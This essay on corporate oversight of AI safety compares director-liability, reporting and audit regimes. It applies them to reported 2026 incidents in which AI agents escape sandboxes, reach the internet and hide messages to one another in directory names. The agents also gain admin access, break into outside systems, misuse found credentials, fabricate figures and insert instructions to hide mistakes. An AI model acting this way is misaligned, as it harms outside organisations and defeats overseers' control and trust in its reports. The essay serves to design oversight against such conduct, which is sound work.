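None of these regimes gives an ordinary board a general duty to investigate on reasonable suspicion, so supporters of the second view have to argue for one by analogy. The regimes do show that professionals and companies can work under an objective test, and that a suspicion can reach directors before anyone has proof.

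### What Star's directors should have asked

Australia applies an objective test to directors themselves. Section 180(1) of its Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can ask a court to fine those who fall short and ban them from managing companies. In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over how they handled signs of money laundering. The defendants included the whole board, and ASIC had not sued an entire board since 2011, according to Mondaq's *ASIC v Bekier*.

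Much of the case concerned Suncity, a "junket" operator, or business that brings wealthy gamblers to a casino. Its turnover at Star reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, and Star gave it a private gaming room called Salon 95. By 16 May 2018 the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had read an internal email about what Suncity was doing there. In July he received a report from the accounting firm KPMG, which found that Star did not ask where junket operators got their money. Justice Michael Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, repeated his earlier finding that the email would have made a reasonable director suspect that "something was seriously wrong". Bekier should have told the other directors what was in the email by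 their meeting on 26 July and recommended that Star at least suspend its dealings with Suncity until it had satisfactory information, but he did neither.

The finding most relevant to a duty to investigate concerns Star's dealings with its bank. Customers had used China UnionPay cards to withdraw more than A$900 million at Star's properties, although the card company prohibited using the cards for gambling. In November 2019 Star sent the bank a misleading email about these transactions. ASIC did not allege that Bekier knew what the email said. But in March 2020 he received a letter stating that the transactions had no gambling component, and he accepted in court that he knew this was false. Justice Lee held that Bekier should then have asked for all of Star's communications with the bank about the cards, and "should have got to the bottom of this". Bekier breached his duty by not asking for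 these documents, even though he did not know their contents, because a reasonable chief executive with the information he had would have asked for them.

The seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the company, had seen much less. Mondaq's *The Star Decision* describes what they received. An independent report in December 2016 found Star's controls on junkets adequate, and a 2017 review by the government's anti-money-laundering agency was also positive. The directors received only a summary of KPMG's 2018 findings, which left out the deficiencies and said management had agreed actions for each recommendation. Their papers for December 2017 did contain a warning, in an appendix, that another junket operator, a Mr Qin, had reportedly been in detention in China in 2012 over alleged money laundering. But the board pack was 235 pages long, and the paper on Mr Qin did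 not direct them to that entry.

The court dismissed the case against all seven. As New Zealand's Institute of Directors summarizes the principle, directors may rely on management unless they know, or ought to know, of a reason not to. Mondaq's *Governance Accountability After ASIC v Bekier & Ors* states that "the obligation shifts from reliance to inquiry" when warning signals emerge. The non-executives had not reached that point. Justice Lee still criticized them for failing to pursue lines of inquiry with rigor, and wrote that their exoneration reflected how ASIC had framed its case and was not an endorsement of how the board had worked.

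So under the objective test, the two remaining executives, who had the facts, were held liable, but the directors, who had not received most of them, were not. The second view was supposed to cure this weakness. A Star director who asked few questions did no worse in court than the one who asked for an extra paper on Mr Qin. The case does show that a court can judge whether someone should have asked for more without finding bad faith, since Justice Lee treated Bekier's failures as negligence. It also shows how little a director needs to do to acquire knowledge. According to Mondaq's *ASIC v Bekier*, an email forwarded with only "FYI" was enough to make the chief executive responsible for knowing what it said.

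On 17 June 2026 the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing corporations for six years. It fined Paula Martin, the former chief legal and risk officer, A$400,000. Two other executives had already settled with ASIC for A$180,000 and A$60,000. In October 2026 the court fined Star A$260 million for its money-laundering violations, which left the company close to administration, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches*.

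The law is not settled. Bekier and Martin appealed on 14 July, and Martin won a stay of her fine in August, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*. Lawyers Weekly reports that one of Bekier's 11 grounds of appeal is that a reasonable director in his position would not have had to ask for all the bank correspondence. If he wins on that point, the case will provide much weaker support for a duty to ask further. ASIC has said it will not appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executives.

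### A test for a safety committee

An equivalent rule for an AI developer could read:

> Anyone who tests, secures or monitors the company's models must report, within 24 hours, any facts that would make a careful person in that job suspect the company has failed to follow its safety framework or a rule made under it. The company must complete a preliminary inquiry within five days of the report and send the result to the safety committee, even if it finds nothing. If the inquiry shows that the suspicion may have substance, the committee must order an investigation.

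The careful-person standard comes from the British statute, and the rising thresholds come from the research rules, though the timetable here is much shorter. The duty to send the committee negative results is a response to what happened at the banks. Without it, directors would again miss the cases that staff had looked at and dropped.

The 27 June alert probably would not have triggered the rule at first, since scanning is normal in a hacking test. But the responders soon found the message board and learned that agents were moving through the network. OpenAI's technical report describes the test sandboxes as separate from the company's internal infrastructure. A careful responder who knew that should have wondered whether the separation had failed.

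Whether that amounts to suspecting a breach depends on OpenAI's internal rules, which are not public. If those rules required the company to keep agents in separate runs apart, or to stop a run if it could not keep them apart, the responders had grounds for suspicion. A report would have been due on 28 June and the result of the inquiry by 3 July. That was the day before the server failed and five days before agents got back onto the internet. Someone who spent those days asking how the agents came to share a server, rather than whether the run needed to stop, would have had a good chance of finding the administrator-level access the agents had gained on 26 June. If the rules only required staff to use their judgment, the draft rule would have required nothing, however alarming the facts were.

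The events of late May make a better case. OpenAI's team saw internet access that the company calls "disallowed", so the team had evidence that a specific restriction was not working. If the restriction was part of the framework or a rule made under it, a careful person would have suspected a breach. The safety committee could have had an inquiry's findings at the beginning of June, more than five weeks before the intrusion. It could also have considered whether to keep training models in an environment where they were learning to get around the rules.

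### Objections

People who can be punished for missing a suspicion but not for reporting too much will report nearly everything. Critics of bank reporting have long made this complaint. The complaint has less force against an internal rule, because a weak report leads only to a short inquiry and does not put a customer's name in a government database. But someone still has to read the reports, and at an AI developer the people best able to judge them are the few engineers who run the tests. The committee could also receive more negative results than it can read carefully. Star's directors had the entry about Mr Qin in their papers, but it did not help them. Each result should therefore begin with a few lines that state which rule the company may have broken and why the matter was closed, short enough that a director will read them.

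Blame is a harder problem, because employees may keep quiet if a report means accusing a colleague. An objective test adds the fear that someone will later accuse them of failing to notice. The on-call staff in June looked into the alert and made what seems to have been an honest judgment. Punishing them for it would teach their successors to write less down. The existing regimes partly address this by protecting the person who reports. For example, Section 10A shields auditors from private lawsuits over their reports to the SEC, and the research rules do not treat honest error as misconduct. A developer could go further and discipline people only for hiding a suspicion, not for misjudging one. An objective test would then put less pressure on individuals, but the company would still face that pressure and could bear it.

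Directors need not face personal liability for carelessness either. A legislature could require developers to open an inquiry on reasonable suspicion and fine those that don't, while Delaware's courts continue to require bad faith before shareholders can recover money from a director. The first view's concern about driving good people off boards is about damages, so it carries little weight against this kind of duty.

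Vague policies are a more serious problem, because nobody can reasonably suspect a breach of a rule that requires almost nothing. A developer that expects an inquiry after every suspected breach has one more reason to use vague terms like "as appropriate" in its framework. The draft rule covers internal rules as well as the framework, but that could discourage managers from writing clear instructions for on-call staff. State minimum standards and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance would both help, but neither would fully solve the problem.

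Finally, it is not clear who the careful person is. Auditors and lawyers have licensing bodies and decades of court rulings on what a competent member of their profession would notice, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable. In June 2026, sensible people could have disagreed about what it meant for agents to leave one another notes during a hacking test, and anyone judging the question now knows what happened next. Australian courts try to assess directors without hindsight, but they are judging a familiar job. A developer could help by giving its staff written examples of what should make them suspicious, such as agents communicating between separate runs or reaching the internet without permission. But as it adds examples, its rule relies less on anyone's suspicion and becomes more like a list of events that automatically start an inquiry.

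## Third view: listed events should start an inquiry automatically

A company can list in advance the events that start an inquiry, which avoids arguments about what a careful person would suspect. For example, if an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox meant to have no internet access, somebody looks into it, even if everyone on the team is sure it was harmless. Supporters of this view worry that even honest staff will too easily find innocent explanations when they have a deadline.

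On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had a partly correct explanation for the signal, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. Their alternative was to stop the run, and executives had reportedly told worried employees that testing had to move as quickly as possible. The person who explains a signal away is often the one who would otherwise have to justify the delay. With a list, someone has already decided which events require an inquiry, weeks earlier and with no particular run at stake.

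A list also makes reporting less personal. Under a suspicion test, an engineer who reports a possible breach is suggesting that a colleague did something wrong, but with a list she only has to report that a listed event happened and when. Directors can also check more easily whether staff followed a list. Logs will usually show whether an agent reached the internet, while people can disagree about whether a careful person would have suspected a breach.

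California's list of critical safety incidents is little help here, because most items on it require deaths or injuries. Two older American regimes apply at a much earlier stage.

### Sixty days for a valve, ten for a toaster

Suppose a manufacturer finds that a safety valve it sold to a nuclear plant contains a cheaper steel than the contract specified. This is a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the contract. Under Part 21 of the US nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*), the manufacturer must evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. Even if its engineers are certain that the cheaper steel is strong enough, they must still do the evaluation. Companies that operate licensed nuclear plants have the same duties, which they can meet through separate rules on reporting events at their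 plants.

Makers of toasters and other household goods follow Part 1115, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission interprets the duty to report dangerous products. It lists seven kinds of information that a firm should study:

- engineering, quality-control or production data;
- safety-related changes to production or design;
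- lawsuits and injury claims;
- results from independent laboratories;
- complaints from consumers;
- information from government agencies;
- information from other firms, including requests to return a product.

A firm that receives one complaint about an overheating toaster must look into it, even though that complaint alone does not oblige the firm to report anything. An event trigger would start a preliminary inquiry in much the same way.

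The two regimes set these deadlines:

| Step | Nuclear parts (Part 21) | Consumer products (Part 1115) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate or investigate | 60 days from discovery, or an interim report to the regulator by then | 10 days, unless the firm can show that a longer period is reasonable |
| Inform the top of the company | 5 working days after an evaluation that finds a defect or a hazardous violation | Normally 5 days at most after a capable employee receives the information |
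| Notify the regulator | 2 days, then a written report within 30 days | 24 hours |

The consumer deadlines don't count weekends and holidays. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) already contained them in the same words. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, kept the 60-day limit in Code of Federal Regulations Part 53, its 2026 rules for advanced reactors. Part 21 itself may change. HPS's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), a schedule from a society of radiation-safety specialists, lists it among the rules the NRC planned to revise.

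The nuclear rule requires a company to tell its leadership only after an evaluation has found a problem. If the engineers decide that the steel is good enough, the directors may never hear about it, although the company must keep the evaluation for five years and let the NRC inspect it. If they find a problem, the company only has to tell a "responsible officer", who may be a vice president. The 60 days start only at "discovery", when the company completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a company that is slow to write things down gains time.

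The consumer rule deals much better with ignorance. The Commission treats a firm as having information once an employee who can appreciate its significance has received it. After ten days, it also treats the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so the firm gains nothing by declining to investigate. A firm can also report a product while denying that it is defective, which makes it easier to report early. AI developers could likewise let staff notify the safety committee of an event while adding that they do not think anyone broke a rule.

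The nuclear timetable would have been too slow for the June alert. It would have given OpenAI until 26 August to evaluate the alert, the day the company published its report on the intrusion. On the consumer timetable, allowing for weekends and the Independence Day holiday, the alert should have reached the chief executive by 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. But an investigation of ten working days that began on 6 July could have lasted until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. That is too long for a first look at agents that are still running. The draft rule's limits of 24 hours for a report and five days for an inquiry would suit a developer better.

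Automatic triggers need not bring harsh penalties for directors. Part 21 requires a company to evaluate every qualifying deviation, whatever anyone believes about it, but imposes its civil penalty on a supplier's director or officer only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify the NRC.

### What OpenAI adopted after July

OpenAI has moved toward event triggers since the intrusion. In August, it said it was adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. OpenAI's examples are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating between agents or test runs without authorization, and bypassing another company's security controls. Its agents did all three between May and July.

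The protocol will also specify who can pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI's published plan does not give these people's names or job titles.

The strictest rule covers the most severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, such as an alert that a model has violated a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI then expects a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page. OpenAI says its eventual goal for severe problems is a fully autonomous shutdown.

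This rule might not have paused the June run. The alert came from a network security tool rather than a reasoning monitor, and staff might have considered scanning a minor matter in a hacking test. If they had ranked it as severe, they would have had to pause, because the alert was accurate and nobody could have shown otherwise. Unless OpenAI defines the severity levels tightly, deciding how severe the activity was would be nearly the same judgment staff made in June, when they decided whether it mattered.

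All of these duties fall on staff, and nothing OpenAI has published requires anyone to tell a director when a trigger is met. The same is true of OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the September scheme that lets any employee flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Any employee can also ask for a case to be made public, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff decide whether it is. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone onto the "Large Investigation" track, the one without a timetable.

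OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review that followed the intrusion, but it could have had a role much earlier. The company could eliminate most of that delay by sending the committee's chair a copy of every on-call alert of the highest severity.

### A catalogue of warning signs

The list below is a proposal for a safety committee and does not describe any company's rules. A notice is a short message sent to the committee's chair within a day. It requires no further step unless the chair asks for one. The chair would also get a notice whenever an event starts a preliminary inquiry or an investigation.

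| Group | Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | Unauthorized act with no apparent harm | A model uploads a file about lakes so that it can cite it (real) | Notice |
| Model behavior | Containment failure | Agents reach the internet from environments that do not allow it (real, May 2026) | Preliminary inquiry |
| Model behavior | Tampering with records | An agent deletes the log entries that record its own commands (invented) | Investigation |
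| Procedure | Skipped test | Two hundred colleagues get a model before its four-day test (invented) | Preliminary inquiry |
| Procedure | Waiver after the fact | On Tuesday a manager signs an exemption for the test that staff skipped on Friday (invented) | Investigation |
| People | Safety complaint | Two employees email executives about weak monitoring (reported, OpenAI) | Preliminary inquiry |
| People | Resignation over safety | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic (real, September 2026) | Notice |
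| People | Alleged retaliation | A tester reports a skipped test and loses access to the test systems a week later (invented) | Investigation |
| Contradiction | Results at odds with a public claim | A company says no agent left its sandbox, but a log records that one did (invented) | Preliminary inquiry |
| Outside reports | Credible evidence from outsiders | Researchers find thousands of agents' posts on a dormant wiki (real, September 2026) | Preliminary inquiry |
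| Outside reports | Official inquiry | The Federal Trade Commission looks into the Hugging Face intrusion (real, 2026) | Investigation |

Five of the eleven events lead to a preliminary inquiry, because one takes somebody only a day or two and many such events will turn out to have innocent explanations. Deciding how strong a warning must be to justify a full investigation requires a separate calculation. The grades are minimums, and a second event of the same kind within a year, or any harm to outsiders, should move the response up a level. OpenAI's agents would have triggered a preliminary inquiry in May by reaching the internet and an investigation in July by breaking into Hugging Face.

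Three of the events go straight to an investigation because a quick inquiry could not be trusted. If an agent has altered the logs, a two-day inquiry based on those logs may reach the wrong answer. A manager who signs a waiver after the fact has already decided that nothing is wrong, and may supervise whoever would conduct the inquiry. Retaliation discourages other employees from answering an inquiry's questions.

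Tampering can be milder than deleting a log. In July, OpenAI discovered that during the training of its GPT-5.6 series, models had inserted instructions into their task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that in August OpenAI found 27 summaries where an unreleased research model had added unrelated instructions. A preliminary inquiry would be enough for cases like these if investigators could still read an unaltered record elsewhere.

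Coxon, a researcher, said people in the industry had good reason to believe that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. This warning is alarming, but it is too broad to suggest that anybody broke a particular rule, so a notice is enough. The chair should still offer a private conversation to anyone who leaves after giving such a warning. If that person describes a skipped test, the committee should treat the conversation as a safety complaint and open an inquiry.

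The list should include evidence that contradicts a company's public claims, because those claims are often the only thing outsiders can check. Such contradictions also carry legal risk, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts said the Hugging Face intrusion was a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. If the company had published a lower rating for those models, someone who had no part in setting the rating should compare it with the new evidence.

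In the wiki case, a preliminary inquiry could quickly have led to an investigation. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An inquiry could have established within hours that OpenAI officials already knew about the agents' activity. The committee would then have needed an investigation to find out who had decided not to disclose it and whether anyone had considered telling the directors.

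An official inquiry should lead to an investigation because the company will have to answer the authorities anyway, and its directors need an account of events that management did not prepare for its own defense. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those investigating the intrusion. They warn that investigators who concentrate on what the model did, rather than on the environment it ran in and the decisions managers made, may build the company's defense for it. A safety committee could make the same mistake, especially when a model's behavior started the inquiry. Every inquiry under the catalogue should therefore establish which rules applied and whether anyone broke them, even if the technical cause is obvious.

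### What a list misses

People base such lists on what has already gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in August that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incident. Before May, few people would have thought to list agents leaving notes for one another on a server meant for software packages. Even a list that OpenAI had updated in June could have missed the second message board in July. The first board consisted of files, but after staff rebuilt the server, agents hid their messages in directory names. A trigger for "agents writing messages in files" would have missed this, while "unauthorized communication between runs" would have covered both boards. Triggers should therefore describe the boundary an agent crossed, not the method it used.

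Even a long-established list can have gaps. In 2022, more than four decades after Part 21 took effect, the NRC's inspector general reported that a US nuclear plant had used counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts on three occasions. Plant operators did not track such parts in the programs they use to correct problems, and NRC staff had identified possible gaps in the reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *NRC*. The staff found no evidence that the parts had endangered any reactor, so the gaps may have done little harm.

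Listing events also gives people a reason to reclassify them. An engineer who wants to keep a test running can't avoid an inquiry by calling a containment failure unimportant, but can still argue that the event wasn't a containment failure. OpenAI did something similar in public when it said that its agents' activity on the wiki was not a security incident. The temptation grows with the amount of work each inquiry takes. Two-day inquiries into the more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint would keep one person busy for about eight months. A company facing that much work will look for narrower definitions. It would do better to let one inquiry cover a group of related events.

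A catch-all clause would help with new kinds of event. The consumer product rules in effect include one, since the seven kinds of information are only examples and the Commission urges firms to report when in doubt. For a developer, the clause could cover any behavior that the designers of a test did not expect. "Unexpected" is an easier standard to apply than "suspicious" because staff do not have to decide whether the behavior was bad. In its technical report, OpenAI describes its agents' use of the server in May as "unexpected", so the clause would have covered it. But new models often surprise their testers, so an event that falls only under the catch-all should produce a notice and nothing more, or staff will soon stop using the clause. The clause also brings back some of the judgment that the list was supposed to remove, since an engineer who wants to avoid a delay can say that she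 expected the behavior.

Reclassification calls for a different remedy. Each week, someone who had no part in a closed case would reread it to check whether staff had categorized the event correctly and had good grounds for closing it. The committee would receive the corrections and add new kinds of event to the list. Developers would have to keep records of dismissed cases, as nuclear suppliers must. A reviewer who opened the file on the June alert the following week would have found the message board in it. With no run to protect, the reviewer could have asked for a second look before the server failed on 4 July. Some reviewers would have accepted the original explanation, but at least two people would then have had to make the same mistake.

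Somebody has to notice an event before a case can be opened and closed. The model apparently uploaded the file about lakes in October 2025, if The Indian Express and Financial Express are describing the same case, and OpenAI discovered it the following May. The skipped four-day test might stay hidden for longer. Skipping it is on the list, but no inquiry will start until somebody compares the access log with the test report.

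## Fourth view: boards should check without waiting for a warning

On the fourth view, a board must regularly check whether the company follows its safety framework, even if nobody has raised a concern. Similarly, outside auditors examine public companies' accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

### Why warnings fail inside an AI developer

A duty that begins with a warning, a suspicion or a listed event depends on somebody noticing a problem. Many industries can rely on outsiders to do so. Customers complain if a toaster catches fire, people fell ill after eating Blue Bell's ice cream, and passengers saw the hole where Boeing's door plug had been. But an AI developer can train a model, use it internally for months and delete it without ever releasing it to customers. If the staff skip a test on that model, nobody outside the company has reason to complain.

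That leaves the employees, one of whom has to notice what happened, realize that it broke a rule, decide to report it and get the report past the managers in between before directors hear of a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 70% of the time. Directors would then hear of about a quarter of all breaches (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). If managers passed on every report, the share would rise only to about a third.

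The companies that most need warnings also get the fewest. Developers that monitor very little get far fewer alerts than those that monitor every test, and their directors may take the lack of alerts as good news. OpenAI's reasoning monitors, for example, were not running on the tests that went wrong in July 2026, so they could not have alerted anyone.

OpenAI has disclosed one breach that outsiders had almost no chance of spotting. The company has a policy against letting a model's written reasoning affect its rewards in training, since a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever its graders like, which would make the reasoning less useful to monitors. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI said that some training runs had accidentally broken this policy, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a secondhand summary of the announcement. The affected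 models included a version of GPT-5.1, which had been on the market since November 2025. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the mistake had made the models harder to monitor, and it asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

Some internal events do become known outside the company. The Business Times points out that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after other people had reported them. But in those cases the agents had left traces on somebody else's system, whereas a skipped test leaves traces only in the company's own files.

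### What OpenAI found in its old logs

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs to look for incidents it had missed, according to its technical report. Reuters reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (Business Standard, 2026) that the wider search covers roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and that OpenAI expects it to take months.

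On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of outside organizations. By early October the figure was more than 100, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this figure covers notices sent by 26 September, so the jump probably reflects loose wording more than a sudden run of discoveries. The figure also includes incidents other than break-ins. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* explains that OpenAI sends a notice when a model may have bypassed security controls or disrupted an online service, or when its misbehavior harmed a website in some other way. One category is "agent spam", in which models post material that the site's owners may have to clean up.

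The most serious of the Australian cases began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The breach happened in June, and the log review uncovered it in mid-August, along with activity at three other Australian public bodies.

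OpenAI discovered these and other incidents at very different speeds:

| Incident | Happened | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025, apparently | 25 May 2026 | About seven months |
| Models misuse Australian government websites | June 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | About two months |
| An agent reads non-public bushfire statistics in New South Wales | June 2026 | Late September 2026 | About three months |
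| Agents take control of an internal server | 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | Nine days |

OpenAI found the server takeover quickly because the server broke. The other incidents caused no disruption inside the company. Financial Express lists three separate incidents that OpenAI discovered, all on 25 May, which suggests that staff were already searching old records before the intrusion. In one, a model looking up earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use.

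The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organizations, which it has not named. Such a delay can mean that a company was slow to find an incident or slow to admit it, and directors need the dates of both discovery and disclosure to tell which.

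The log reviews are good but imperfect evidence for the fourth view. The records existed all along, and nobody had searched them properly. However, OpenAI says hindsight made it better at recognizing this kind of behavior, and an auditor in early June would hardly have thought to look for notes between agents on a server meant for software packages. But that auditor could have asked the simpler question of whether any environment that was supposed to be offline had connected to the internet, and by then at least one had.

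### An auditor who answers to the board

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that developers should have internal auditors, as is common in other large companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board and are independent of senior management. They check whether the company's controls exist and work, but don't operate the controls themselves. Schuett adds that they could receive concerns from employees who don't trust the usual channels.

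OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is too close to the company's leadership to do this job, and few developers promise anything better. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% for involving internal audit, although some may have auditors whom their frameworks do not mention.

An internal auditor could catch the skipped four-day test by comparing the access log with the test report. This would take perhaps ten minutes and require no theory about the model or tip from an employee.

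### Outside reviews

Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, but a company could voluntarily start earlier. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In a compliance review, an independent firm assesses whether the developer follows its own framework. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the framework is any good. They found that Anthropic and G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to compliance reviews.

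Their reviewers could come from the Big Four accounting firms, from consulting, law or security firms, or from specialists in testing or auditing AI. They suggest three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What they examine | How the company says it governs itself | Also internal procedures, with staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
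| How they judge | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of specific controls |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay to anything | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until the key areas comply |
| How often | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The level of review greatly affects what a reviewer can find. A minimalist reviewer would read organization charts and published policies, and would never see the evidence of the skipped test in the access log. At the middle level, the reviewer might learn of the skipped test if one of the two hundred colleagues mentioned it in an interview. Only the comprehensive review covers the log itself. It would also turn the framework into testable statements, such as "nobody outside the test team has access before the test report is signed".

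Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Such disclosures would have been useful at OpenAI, where employees reportedly felt that managers had dismissed their concerns.

A lot can happen at an AI developer between annual reviews. Agents posted their first note on OpenAI's server on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days later. An annual review on a random date would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling between the two, while at least one monthly check would have fallen in that period. Outside firms can't sensibly come every month, so internal auditors have to do the frequent checks, with the annual review testing whether they do their job.

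### Closed alerts and near misses

Auditors can reread every closed case when a list of triggers produces a few each week. Staff also dismiss thousands of routine alerts without opening a case, which is too many to reread, so auditors have to take a sample. If staff wrongly dismiss 2% of alerts, an auditor who rereads 50 chosen at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rereading 150 raises the chance to 95%.

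Random samples tend to catch common mistakes but miss rare ones. If staff closed 5,000 alerts in a month and only one mattered, a sample of 150 would have a 3% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore read every closed alert in which a model may have crossed a boundary, and sample the rest. Under this rule, they would have read the June alert.

AI can help choose which conversations people review. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations with its models, starting with those where the user's mood seems to have worsened. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior, and the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. But a judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging, so a person should also read some of the conversations in which the judge finds no violation.

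Aviation uses confidential reports to collect safety information that people would rather not disclose. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The US government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes the names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

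A developer could run a similar scheme through its internal auditors. An engineer who closed an alert overnight and later doubted the decision could report the mistake without fear of discipline. The team leader who knowingly skipped the four-day test would get no protection and would be unlikely to report it, but any of the two hundred colleagues could.

Developers could also warn one another, which United could not do for TWA. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported an incident in a hacking exercise. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and they did have access. In one test, the target's made-up name was also a real domain. Any developer that runs such exercises could make the same mistake, and if it heard about this incident, it could check its own target names in an afternoon.

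### Handling an internal incident

Regular checks will turn up problems that no outsider is pressing the company to deal with. The procedure proposed below uses the same time limits as the draft rule on reasonable suspicion. It applies both to a misbehaving model and to a breach without an incident.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | Immediately |
| 2. Stop or limit the activity | The same day, or within 30 minutes if a dangerous run is in progress |
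| 3. Tell the chair of the safety committee | 24 hours after discovery |
| 4. Hold a preliminary inquiry | Five days after the chair is told |
| 5. Decide whether to investigate | Two working days after the inquiry ends |
| 6. Decide whom to tell outside the company | Together with step 5, or sooner if outsiders may be at risk |
| 7. Record the reasons for closing the case | Before it closes |

Suppose the team leader gave two hundred colleagues the untested model on Friday 5 March and ran the test from Monday to Thursday the following week. On Tuesday 6 April, an internal auditor making the usual monthly comparison notices that the test came after the model was shared.

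The auditor first copies the access log, the test report and the team's messages from that week to storage that the team can't alter. The company normally deletes access logs after 60 days, so the main evidence would have been gone by May. The auditor also saves the exact version of the model that the colleagues used, because an investigator may want to test it again.

There is no reason to withdraw the model, which has since passed its test. But the same team plans to hand out its next model on Friday 9 April, and the auditor has that postponed until someone confirms that the test is complete. Whoever stops an activity should also check that it has stopped. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research models behind the intrusion by 23 July, and then found another version from the same family still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

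On Wednesday morning the committee's chair receives a four-sentence note. It names the rule, gives the two dates, and says that the auditor knows of no harm and that the next model is on hold. It contains no speculation about motives. The chair, a professor with a full day of teaching, can read it between classes.

The preliminary inquiry takes until Friday. The team leader admits the early release and explains that the deadline was fixed. No one had approved an exemption. Logs of the model's activity from 5 to 11 March show nothing alarming. The investigator then checks the team's previous three models and finds that one of them also went to colleagues in November, before its test.

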